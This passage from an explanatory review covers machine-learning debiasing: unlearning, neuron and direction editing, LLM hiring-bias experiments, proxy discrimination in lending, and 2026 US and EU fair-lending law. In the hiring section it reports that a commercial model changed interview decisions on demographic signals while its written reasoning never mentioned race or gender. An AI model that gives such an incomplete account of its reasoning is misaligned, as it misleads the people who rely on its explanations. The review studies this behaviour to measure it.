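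| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 65.23 | 49.18 | 53.61 |

The copied changes lowered the language score by 1.24 points for Llama and 0.02 for Mistral. Liu and colleagues conclude that bias becomes fixed during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, and that ordinary fine-tuning cannot change it. They expect every model fine-tuned from an unbiased base model to be essentially unbiased too.

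The first part of this is plausible. Llama's untreated score was 67.69 before instruction tuning and 66.04 after, and Mistral's also barely changed, so most of the preference probably existed before tuning. But the fact that the change still worked when copied into the tuned model adds little evidence about where the bias came from. Instruction tuning leaves most weights close to their old values, so a change that makes stereotyped sentences less likely in the base model should have a similar effect in the tuned model, even if some of the bias arose during tuning.

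In Liu and colleagues' own comparison, plain training on anti-stereotyped sentences lowered Mistral's score from 65.19 to 47.56, which conflicts with the claim that fine-tuning cannot change the bias. Instruction tuning may have left the bias unchanged because its examples had little to do with stereotypes.

Testing their prediction about later models requires debiasing a base model first and fine-tuning it afterwards. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, did this with two much older models, BERT and the smallest GPT-2. They debiased BERT by training it on text with the gendered words swapped, then fine-tuned it on online comments labelled by gender. On one test of how strongly the model associates men's and women's names with topics such as career and family, fine-tuning increased the effect from 0.785 to 1.963, where zero means no association. The model's CrowS-Pairs score went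 from 55.34 to 47.71. The fine-tuned model appeared more biased on the first test and less biased on the second, but both scores changed considerably. The results may not carry over to models with billions of parameters, but they are a reason to test a debiased model again after any further training.

### What happened when others ran BiasUnlearn

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MASCRDM*, reran BiasUnlearn on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to compare it with their own system, which monitors a model for bias during training. On CrowS-Pairs, BiasUnlearn had a stereotype score of 61.74 on Qwen, against 64.46 for the comparison model, and 63.59 on Llama, against 65.38. The test has 1,508 sentence pairs, so these improvements amount to about 41 and 27 pairs. BiasUnlearn still had the lowest score of all the methods on both models, including Zhang and colleagues' own.

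Even the small improvement may be overstated. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the comparison models on instructions mixed with stereotyped examples from StereoSet, which could have raised those models' scores. BiasUnlearn started from models fine-tuned on the instructions alone.

The rerun did not exactly repeat the original experiment, which may explain part of the difference in results. For Llama, it used 2,123 StereoSet items, about a sixth as many as Liu and colleagues, and held none back for validation, although the swapping and stopping rules are meant to use separate examples. Zhang and colleagues also do not report a StereoSet score after training, so it is unclear whether the method worked on StereoSet but failed to generalise, or did not work properly in the first place.

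They also used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some questions give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown", while others include enough to identify the person. Llama's accuracy rose from 41.54% to 56.55% on the questions with too little information, but fell from 52.62% to 41.31% on the others. We would expect this if the model had started to answer "unknown" more often, even when the text contained the answer. The language score on StereoSet can't detect this damage, because preferring "soft" to "fish" requires very little reasoning.

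In a second rerun, the bias often reversed. *WarBias* (2026) tested stereotypes about veterans and people displaced by war, in two languages including Ukrainian. It applied BiasUnlearn and another unlearning method to six models, training separate LoRA additions for each group and language. The claims in the test sentences did not appear in training in any wording. BiasUnlearn significantly lowered the stereotype score in 20 of 24 cases, by 7.2 to 50.9 points, so its effect extends beyond the sentences it trains on. But in most of the Ukrainian cases across the two methods, the score fell to between 20 and 35, which means the models now preferred the counter-stereotype.

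### Finding neurons with integrated gradients

We can look for the parts of a model that produce a stereotype instead of training the whole model against it. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes and passes on. We can miss neurons that matter a lot if we measure each one's effect on bias in the obvious way, by taking the slope, or gradient, of the bias with respect to that number.

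Suppose the bias B grows with a neuron's value h until h reaches 1 and then stays level, so that B = min(h, 1), and suppose h is 2. The slope there is zero, which suggests that the neuron has no effect. Yet switching the neuron off would reduce the bias from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the slope over all values between zero and the actual one, and multiplying by the actual value:

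IG(h) = h × ∫₀¹ B′(αh) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the reduction from switching the neuron off. Lin and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.

The first step is to find words that provoke the bias. GPT-4 suggests adjectives and nouns, and a program inserts each one into sentences such as "The gender of this gentle person is". The program then calculates the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. A split of 50 to 50 between male and female has an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 90 to 10 has 0.33. The words that produce the lowest entropy provoke the most bias. For Llama-3.1, the top five adjectives for gender were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet".

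Lin and colleagues then measure bias in two ways. The forward version uses one divided by the entropy, so a neuron scores highly if it makes the model more certain of a person's group. The backward version puts the group in the prompt and measures how much the model's predictions of the loaded words differ between groups. In both versions, they rank the neurons that feed the model's final layer, take the top 10% to 40%, and fix each at the same constant, such as 1 or −2. This is a blunt intervention, since up to 40% of the numbers that reach the final layer no longer depend on the text.

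They chose the percentage and the constant by trial on validation items. There were too few religion items to split, so they tuned and tested on the same ones, and the improvement from 56.94 to 51.35 on Llama-3.1 probably overstates the effect. For gender, the forward version lowered the stereotype score from 77.34 to 68.75 without lowering the language score. The percentages imply a test set of 128 items, so the model's preference changed on a net 11 items.

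The results were better on WinoBias, where the model chooses a pronoun in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because ___ did not like the design". The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between how often the model made the stereotyped choice and the opposite one. As a check, Lin and colleagues also fixed the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.2 3B | Mistral-7B |
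|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 25.3 | 91.4 | 22.5 |
| Forward version | 5.1 | 18.7 | 17.9 |
| Random neurons, forward settings | 25.7 | 53.6 | 33.3 |
| Backward version | 1.0 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| Random neurons, backward settings | 19.7 | 56.6 | 23.8 |

The selected neurons did better than random ones in every case, so the scores contain information about which neurons matter. But Lin and colleagues are wrong to say that random neurons do not reduce the bias at all, because in Llama-3.2 random neurons closed about two-fifths of the gap. Some of the improvement in that model seems to come from disturbing it, regardless of which neurons are chosen. Lin and colleagues do point out that a model reduced to random output would show almost no bias. In their trials on gender, fixing 40% of the neurons at −2 brought Llama-3.1's stereotype score to 46.15, but its language score dropped to 71.09.

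### Erasing a direction

A language model represents each word in its input as a list of numbers, called activations, that can be treated as a point in space. If the points for words about men and words about women differ mainly along one direction, removing that direction should remove the difference. Null-space projection does this by training a linear classifier to predict gender from the points, then projecting every point onto the classifier's null space, the set of points where its weights contribute nothing to the score. If a new classifier can still predict gender from the projected points, the procedure repeats.

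Suppose there are only two numbers, and the average for women is (3, 5) and for men (0, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction of length 1 is u = (0.6, 0.8). If the classifier uses this direction, the projection of a point v is

v′ = v − (v · u) u

For women, v · u is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, and subtracting 5.8 u gives (−0.48, 0.36). For men, v · u is 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 u also gives (−0.48, 0.36), so the two averages are now equal.

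The projection can also remove useful information. Suppose the second number represents a job applicant's experience. The projection shrinks the distance between two women at (3, 5) and (3, 6) from 1 unit to 0.6, because the erased direction partly represents experience.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe a later method, LEACE, which showed that perfect linear erasure is possible. Erasure is perfect when the groups have identical average activations. A linear classifier trained in the usual way, such as a logistic regression, can then do no better than one that ignores the activations.

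This guarantee does not extend to more complex classifiers. Suppose women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), and a logistic regression fitted to these four points does no better than chance. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. The later layers of a language model are not linear, so they could in principle use such a pattern. The guarantee also covers only the kind of text the researchers used to estimate the averages.

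Moving every point's position along u to zero can put the activations far from anything the model has met in training. Affine editing moves it to the midpoint between the groups instead:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

In the example, b is 3.3, halfway between 5.8 and 0.8. Both averages move to (1.5, 3), the midpoint of the original two. Karvonen and Marks used the affine version because, in their early tests, plain projection left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

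Editing a model's representations can reverse a bias instead of removing it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes an unlearning method that had this effect on Mistral-7B. The model chose the stereotype on 60.8% of StereoSet questions before unlearning and 36.6% after, while the share on which it chose the anti-stereotype rose from 31.4% to 53.5%.

### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

Karvonen and Marks applied affine editing to hiring decisions, which have more obvious consequences than sentence completions. They gave language models real résumés for information technology jobs, varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Each prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the results below are averages across all four.

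With short, simple prompts, the instructions kept differences in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial difference in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had differences of 6 to 9 points with the description of Meta.

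Whenever the differences appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so they don't seem to be the main cause. BiasUnlearn makes stereotypes less likely and anti-stereotypes more likely, so it isn't clear that it would help with a bias in this direction, and could make it worse.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial difference, but the difference returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and none of its written reasoning mentioned race or gender.

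Karvonen and Marks used four open models because editing activations requires access to them. They averaged each group's activations over a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, and used these averages to calculate one direction for race and one for gender. They scaled each direction to account for some numbers in the activations varying more than others. Then, while the model read each résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups along both directions, at every layer and every word.

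The edit reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college or a mostly white university of similar standing. The directions evidently capture something more general than the explicit signals, such as names, that they came from. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.10 points for Mistral Small and 3.71 points for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3.

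Earlier evidence was less encouraging. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) found the part of a small Gemma model's activations that encoded race in university admissions, and used it to debias hiring decisions. The bias score fell from 7.28 to 2.67. The same approach had no meaningful effect in Llama 3.2, and they concluded that models represent race differently in different tasks. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer, and either difference might explain why their directions carried over. Until someone tests these two differences separately, a company would have to test the edit on its own model and task.

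The hiring tests were also simpler than real recruitment. Most had no detailed job description, and they covered only two racial groups and two genders. They compared versions of the same résumé, so they measured the effect of the demographic signal, as counterfactual bias does in the loan model, and not the gap between real groups of applicants.

### Several components that do the same work

A successful edit doesn't prove that researchers have found the one component responsible for the bias, because a model can contain several components with the same effect. Suppose two neurons, h₁ and h₂, each have the value 1 and make the model more likely to write "she" after "nurse", and the bias is min(h₁ + h₂, 1). Switching off either neuron alone leaves the bias at 1, while switching off both reduces it to 0. The baker's loan application raised the same problem, because two identical past refusals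 each made the other unnecessary.

Integrated gradients give different answers here depending on the path. Lin and colleagues' formula, as written, raises one neuron from zero while the others keep their values. With the second neuron at 1, the bias is already at its maximum, so raising the first adds nothing and it scores zero. The second scores zero for the same reason. If we instead raise both together, the slope for each neuron is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each scores 0.5. A search that uses the first path would miss both neurons, although together they cause all of the bias.

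Lin and colleagues' own results suggest that this worry applies in practice. They repeated their experiment on the first layer of each model instead of the last. In Llama-3.1, the average forward score for nationality was about 55,000 times smaller in the first layer, which seems to rule that layer out as a cause. Yet editing the first layer lowered the stereotype score from 68.43 to 64.96, almost as much as editing the last layer, which lowered it to 64.88. In Llama-3.2, the backward version worked better for nationality in the first layer (57.36) than in the last (62.93). For gender, editing the last layer worked better in both models.

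Jeoung and Diesner used a different method, causal mediation analysis, to look for where harmful associations are located in the model. They compared the model's preference between "she" and "he" after "The engineer said that" with its preference after "The woman said that". To isolate a neuron's contribution, they ran the engineer prompt but changed only that neuron, giving it the value it had for the woman prompt. Debiasing and fine-tuning altered the effects of neurons in the first two layers the most, and Jeoung and Diesner suggest that the harmful associations may originally be located there. The result could equally mean that these training methods make their largest changes in those layers.

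A language model processes a prompt through many layers, and an edit at any of them may weaken a stereotype in the answer. A successful edit therefore identifies one place where the bias can be changed, but edits elsewhere may work just as well. To establish that one component is solely responsible, researchers would have to show that the rest of the model cannot produce the bias without it, even after further training. Karvonen and Marks edit every layer, so they do not have to choose one. If they had edited only one, later layers might have recovered the candidate's race from information the linear edit had left behind.

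## Proxies such as postcode, and why bias survives when its source is removed

In the invented loan model, the postcode is known to carry the bias. The lender can delete that column from its records and retrain the model, but much of the gap between the groups can remain because other columns may hold nearly the same information.

### What counts as a proxy

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, separate proxy capacity, the extent to which a feature reveals the protected attribute, from proxy use, the model's reliance on that feature. In symbols, a feature X has some capacity as a proxy for group A if

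P(A | X = x) ≠ P(A)

for at least one value x. Half of the lender's applicants belong to group A, but 80% of the northern ones do, so the postcode has capacity. The model also uses it, because changing only the postcode moves the chance of approval from 80% to 40%.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) starts from a stricter definition, in which a proxy must perfectly predict the protected attribute and have a causal effect on the output. The lender's postcode would not meet it, and neither would most of the features that worry regulators. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compared many definitions and concluded that the term covers several related concerns.

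How to treat a proxy depends partly on whether it also predicts the outcome. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper by staff of the French banking and insurance supervisor, repeats two examples from the European Commission. A car insurer that charged by height would charge men more on average, although height has no objective link to accidents. Men also tend to drive cars with bigger engines, but engine size is directly related to risk, so it predicts claims as well as sex.

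The lender's postcode is like height if northerners and southerners repay equally often, and like engine size if northerners repay more often. The staff's past decisions can't show which is true because they record approvals, not repayments. Training on those decisions can also lead a model to use a feature like height, because if the staff favoured one group, any feature that reveals the group helps predict their decisions.

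A set of features can also reveal the group when no single feature does. Weerts and colleagues call such a set a complex proxy, and call a single feature that reveals the group a simple proxy. The earlier example of four points is an extreme case, because neither coordinate alone provides any information about gender but their product determines it.

### Dropping the postcode

Suppose the lender's records also show which branch handled each application, North or South. In each postcode, 90% of applicants used their local branch and 10% used the other. The branch has no other connection with group or with the staff's decisions. The lender deletes the postcode and retrains the model on the same 1,000 decisions, with the branch as its only input.

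| | North branch | South branch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants living in North | 450 | 50 |
| Applicants living in South | 50 | 450 |
| Past approvals | 360 + 20 = 380 (76%) | 40 + 180 = 220 (44%) |
| Applicants in group A | 370 | 130 |
| Applicants in group B | 130 | 370 |

The new model approves 76% of applicants at the North branch and 44% at the South branch. For the two groups, this gives

Group A: (370 × 0.76 + 130 × 0.44) / 500 = 67.7%

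Group B: (130 × 0.76 + 370 × 0.44) / 500 = 52.3%

The gap falls from 24 points to about 15. The ratio between the groups rises from 0.67 to 0.77, which is still below the 80% threshold.

We can see where the 15 points come from by treating the gap as a product. With the postcode, the groups differed by 60 points in how many lived in North, and the postcodes differed by 40 points in approvals, and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With the branch, the same two differences are 48 and 32 points, and 0.48 × 0.32 ≈ 0.154. If the replacement feature matches the postcode with probability m, each difference shrinks by a factor of 2m − 1, so

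gap = 0.24 × (2m − 1)²

A feature that matches the postcode only 75% of the time leaves a gap of 6 points. If the lender has nine such features with independent mismatches, most of the nine will match the postcode in 95% of cases, and a model that follows the majority will have a gap of 19.5 points. Someone who checked the features one at a time could approve all nine, because each gap may look harmless on its own.

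Dropping the proxy column is sometimes enough to prevent proxy discrimination. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) defines such discrimination causally, as a change in the predictions when someone intervenes to change the proxy. It shows that ignoring the proxy prevents this as long as the proxy does not affect any other feature. This condition fails for the lender, since people who move from North to South will usually change branches. Even where it holds, the groups' approval rates may still differ, because a remaining feature can be correlated with the postcode without being affected by it.

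### What each repair leaves in the data

The approval gap between groups depends on two links, one between group and postcode and one between postcode and approval. The repairs in the previous sections weaken the second link, either in the data or only in the model, but they leave the first in place because they don't change where people live.

Deleting 250 southern refusals closes the gap, but four in five southerners still belong to group B. If the lender later adds 1,000 new decisions by the same staff, the South will have 400 approvals in 750 records, or 53.3%, and the retrained model will have a 16-point gap.

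Deleting the postcode leaves the branch in place, so the 15-point gap remains. For much the same reason, the Fast Model Debias update left a parity gap when it targeted the effect of the sex entry in the Adult data.

Editing a component changes the model but not the records. The lender could close the gap by setting South's approval rate to 80% by hand, but further training on the original records would move the rate back toward 40%. With a squared loss and a step size of 0.1, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so after ten steps the rate is 54% and the gap is about 26 points. After 50 steps, almost the whole gap has returned. Similarly, erasing a direction for gender in a language model does not change the training sentences in which nurses are women.

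Further training restores a bias only if the training examples link the group to the outcome through something the model can detect, and if the training can change the parts of the model that respond to it. New decisions by unbiased staff would reopen the lender's gap only if repayment differed between the postcodes. A lender may also remove a bias carefully and then update the model every month with decisions that contain it, which is harder to notice.

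### Unlearning a feature

Most unlearning methods remove whole records or whole classes. If the unwanted influence is skin colour, every photograph of a person shows it, so deleting the affected records would leave nothing to train on. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Too Much*, propose removing a feature instead, and suggest this as a remedy for bias. They aim for a model that performs as though it had never seen that feature in the training data.

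When the training pictures have labels for the feature, the method uses three networks. The original model does its usual task, such as recognising a scene. A "remover" masks parts of each picture. An adversary predicts the feature from the masked picture, such as whether the person is a man or a woman. Training rewards the remover for masks that make the adversary fail but still let the original model succeed. The method alternates between training the remover and fine-tuning the original model on the masked pictures.

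Xu and colleagues train one layer of the network, without labels, so that different groups of its outputs respond to different visible patterns, such as a nose or a mouth. They then filter out the unwanted pattern and fine-tune the model on what is left. The method suits features with a definite shape better than diffuse ones such as age.

They report that both versions worked on several models and image datasets. They judged success by how strongly the feature remained correlated with the model's task, by changes in accuracy, and by pictures showing which parts of an image the model responded to. These checks show whether the model still relies on the feature, but they are weaker evidence about discrimination because they don't compare outcomes for groups of people.

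The loan example also shows that the goal is ambiguous. If the lender retrains the model without postcodes, the result meets the definition, but the gap is still 15 points. An adversary could still guess the postcode from the branch with 90% accuracy, so the remover would have to hide the branch as well. The model would then approve 60% of everyone. The adversarial version therefore aims to remove more than the definition requires, which helps reduce bias. But it reduces accuracy if the branch also carries useful information, and it can remove only what the adversary can find.

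### Adjusting a proxy instead of removing it

A lender with hundreds of features first has to find the proxies among them. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) offers a test for them and a repair. Sharma works for the online lender Upstart, which paid for the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

The test divides a feature's values into regions and flags the feature if a group's share of the people in any region reaches a threshold

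T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all the people and B is the strength of evidence required. B says how many times likelier a member of the group must be than a non-member to fall into that region. A fixed threshold of 95% would demand a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%, so proxies for small groups would almost never count.

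Checking each region catches signals that an average misses. Mutual information, a common measure of the overall association between two variables, is misleading on the Adult income data. By that measure, a native country of "United States" is more informative about being Asian or a Pacific Islander than "China", "India" or "Vietnam", all of which Sharma's test flags.

The test is less reassuring when applied to the invented lender. Group A makes up 80% of the northerners, which corresponds to a B of 4, and 74% of those at the North branch, which corresponds to a B of about 2.8. At a threshold of B = 3, a conventional level for evidence worth reporting, the test flags the postcode but passes the branch, which still produces a 15-point gap. At B = 19, the threshold Sharma uses in the synthetic tests, both pass. Sharma intends the test to detect the use of group information, not unequal results,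 and recommends that lenders check for both.

US lenders rarely know their applicants' race, so they estimate it, often from surnames and addresses. Sharma warns that the test fails when the estimate relies on the same information as the feature, for example when the feature is a ZIP code.

The repair calculates a correction from the person's other features and adds it to the flagged feature. Training keeps these corrections small while lowering the group's highest share in any region. The lender needs group labels for this training but not to use the finished model.

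Sharma tried it on 2018 Californian census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Low education was a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", which made up 11.7% of the people. Accuracy is measured by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Education feature | Group's highest share in any region (lower bound) | AUC compared with removal |
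|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 29.4% | +0.0102 |
| Adjusted by a neural network, medium strength | 16.1% | +0.0079 |
| Blurred with strong random noise | 19.5% | −0.0003 |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0 |

The adjusted feature kept about three-quarters of the benefit and, on its own, revealed much less about the group. Adding random noise instead hid less about the group and removed all of the benefit.

The income model receives the adjusted feature together with the other features, and the correction is a fixed function of those other features. A flexible enough model could learn that function, subtract the correction and recover the original education level. The correction may therefore turn a simple proxy into a complex one, which could partly explain why the model keeps so much of its accuracy. Sharma acknowledges that the framework doesn't cover complex proxies, and doesn't report the approval or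 prediction gaps between groups, which would show whether the correction made the results fairer.

### A real lender's applications

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. None of the models had sensitive attributes as inputs. Even so, a logistic regression gave a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnic and socioeconomic background, favourable decisions at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants, which happens to be the same ratio as the invented lender's. The journal *Risks* has since published a peer-reviewed version of the paper.

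On the equal opportunity measure, the group's creditworthy members received favourable decisions at a rate 16.5 points lower than other creditworthy applicants. Real differences in repayment explain this gap less fully than they explain the low ratio.

A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but less equal, with a ratio of 0.58. We would expect this if the network had combined several weak features to infer group membership more accurately. The gap could also arise because the network predicted real differences in default more precisely. Telling these explanations apart would require testing how well the features predict group membership, and how much of the gap disappears once they no longer predict it.

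Alcarva then tried methods that use group labels to reduce the disparity. Reweighing, which gives more weight to rare combinations of group and outcome, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model if a second model can guess the group from its output, reached 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. The resulting model was both fairer and more accurate than the simplest model, an untreated logistic regression. These methods change training as a whole and do not identify particular records or features to forget. The data come from one lender, and other lenders may lose more accuracy.

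### Whether to remove a proxy that predicts repayment

Suppose 80% of northern applicants would repay, 60% of southern ones would, and the lender has money for 500 loans. If it knows only the postcode, it will lend to all 500 northerners, and 400 will repay. If it ignores the postcode and draws names at random, about 350 will repay.

The case for keeping the postcode is that it would prevent those 50 extra defaults, which cost the lender money and harm the borrowers. Chhun and colleagues explain that EU consumer protection rules treat loans that people can't repay, rather than refusals, as the main danger. They add that insurers and banks can't stay in business without distinguishing people by risk, and that many useful measures of risk are correlated with protected attributes. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but Sharma notes that lenders still accept them as legitimate.

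The first argument against the postcode rule is that it refuses all 300 southerners who would have repaid. Among creditworthy applicants, 84% of group A get a loan, compared with only 25% of group B. Drawing names at random would raise the number of loans to group B from 100 to 250. Chhun and colleagues also point out that a proxy may predict risk because of earlier inequality in education, work or access to credit. A model that treats the proxy as neutral perpetuates that disadvantage, and its refusals affect the data used to train the next model.

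The remedy depends largely on what the postcode stands for. If southerners repay less often because more of them have insecure jobs, the lender can ask about jobs directly and stop refusing southerners whose jobs are secure. The group gap may not close, but fewer people will be refused because of their neighbours' circumstances. Engine size differs from postcode because it affects the risk itself. Where no better measure exists, a lender can weaken the proxy. Sharma's example is the length of a person's credit history, which helps to predict repayment but also reveals age. Capping the length would hide the ages of the oldest applicants and keep some of the information.

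Using a trait or its proxy can be unlawful even when it predicts accurately. Women have fewer car accidents than men on average, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could not base prices on sex from December 2012. The ban extends in principle to proxies for sex, unless the insurer can show that using them is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim.

### The law in late 2026

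The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be illegal because of its results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abolished that test in April 2026. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), makes a neutral criterion illegal only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group that opposes it.

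A lender that chose postcodes to keep out group B would still break the law. If its model used postcodes only because they predicted past approvals, the lender would probably not be liable under this rule, even with a 24-point gap. The lender also cannot add race or sex to its scoring model to correct errors, because age is the only protected characteristic the rule allows as a variable.

The CFPB argues that the Act's text doesn't mention effects, unlike that of some other civil rights laws, and that liability for effects may push lenders to take race into account. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report saying courts could consider effects, and argued that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt AI. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Act covers effects. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a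 Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The new rule matters less for mortgages because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does cover discriminatory effects. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) explains that the rule matters most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans. State laws may also apply. New Jersey has adopted its own rule on discriminatory effects, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association argues the state's rule pushes lenders towards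 race-conscious choices. That objection could also affect methods for reducing bias, most of which need group labels during training. Sharma notes that the legality of using group labels this way is unsettled.

In the EU, a lender can discriminate without intending to. Chhun and colleagues, whose paper is not an official position of the French supervisor, describe indirect discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that is likely to put some people at a particular disadvantage. It is illegal unless the lender has an objective and proportionate justification. Evidence that postcodes predict repayment would help justify using them, but the lender would also have to show that relying on them is proportionate.

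The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of such systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them, but it doesn't list forbidden proxies. The consumer credit directive requires lenders to judge creditworthiness on relevant and proportionate information, mainly income, spending and financial situation, and bans them from using data from social networks. A lender would normally need data on ethnic origin to find out whether postcode is a proxy for it, but the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits lenders from processing such data except in a few narrowly defined cases.

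## How to tell a removed bias from a hidden one

Two models can make the same decisions now and behave very differently after their next update. Suppose both classify short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse. The earlier layers of each model turn a biography into two numbers. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds that the person is a surgeon. The first number, which is the same in both models, is positive for words about surgery and negative for words about nursing. The second number is always 0 in Model 1. In Model 2 it is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, but the last layer gives it a weight of 0.

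The two models give the same answer for every biography, so testing their answers can't distinguish them. A probe can distinguish them because it is a small classifier that uses a model's internal numbers instead of its answers. The probe predicts gender perfectly from Model 2's internal numbers. Its predictions from Model 1's are no better than chance, as long as the test biographies include as many men as women in each job and describe their work in the same words.

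Further training also distinguishes a removed bias from a hidden one. Final-layer retraining means freezing the earlier layers and training only the last one again on the original data. Suppose that data has equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, but 80% of the surgeons are men and 80% of the nurses are women. In Model 2, the weight on gender rises from 0 to ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If a biography fits both jobs equally well, Model 2 now gives a man an 80% chance of being a surgeon and a woman a 20% chance. Model 1 still gives both 50%, because its second number is 0 and multiplying it by any weight still gives 0.

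Some biases reappear on new inputs without any further training. Suppose a third model gets one number from a person's pronouns and another from their first name. Each number is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and their weights are 1.39 for the pronouns and −1.39 for the name. The two effects cancel in any biography that contains both. If a biography leaves out the first name, only the pronouns count, and the predictions return to 80% for men and 20% for women.

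We can call a bias removed if it stays absent on new kinds of input, if a probe can't recover the information behind it, and if further training brings back no more of it than the same training would produce in a model that never had it. A bias is hidden if the usual tests don't detect it but at least one of these checks does. Most real models fall in between, and the checks can disagree. Model 2, for example, passes the check on new inputs but fails the other two.

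### The argument that unlearning only hides bias

Sceptics of debiasing can put their case in three premises:

1. After unlearning, the model passes tests of its output.
2. Someone can still read the bias out of the model, or restore it with further training.
3. A bias that someone can restore matters when people use the model.

If all three premises are true, a good test result gives an employer or lender little assurance. Most of the research has examined the second premise, but nearly all of the early evidence comes from debiasing methods other than unlearning.

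### Words that still cluster by gender

The debate began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. Researchers had measured a word's gender bias by its position along the line from "she" to "he", and two methods had drastically reduced bias by that measure. One used a projection to move every gender-neutral word to zero on that line. The other trained new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users can drop.

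Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender information that remained in word vectors after debiasing. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias before debiasing and the 500 with the strongest female bias, and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

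| | Projection, before | Projection, after | Separate coordinate, before | Separate coordinate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts original gender bias | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Guessing would score about 50% in both tests. The scores are high because moving words along one line barely changes their distances from one another. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", words that had the same bias.

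The test words were extreme cases. The female list included "breastfeeding" and "sew", and the male list "teammates" and "knee surgery", so a program could separate many of them by topic without any information about gender itself. Gonen and Goldberg would probably accept this, because they worry about topics that imply gender. They describe a résumé classifier that learns to favour men from words that are only implicitly male. They did not build this classifier, so their results show that a later model could pick up the bias, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does.

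*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) found the same weakness in models that embed photographs and text together. It tested a method that replaces the 100 coordinates it ranks as most informative about a protected attribute. Afterwards, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting race, gender or age from photographs of faces had dropped by less than 1%.

### Measuring how easily a probe can read something

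A probe's accuracy can mislead, because a probe with enough training data may memorise its examples or learn a pattern that is hard to extract from the model. Later studies therefore measure how hard the pattern is to extract, using a quantity called compression.

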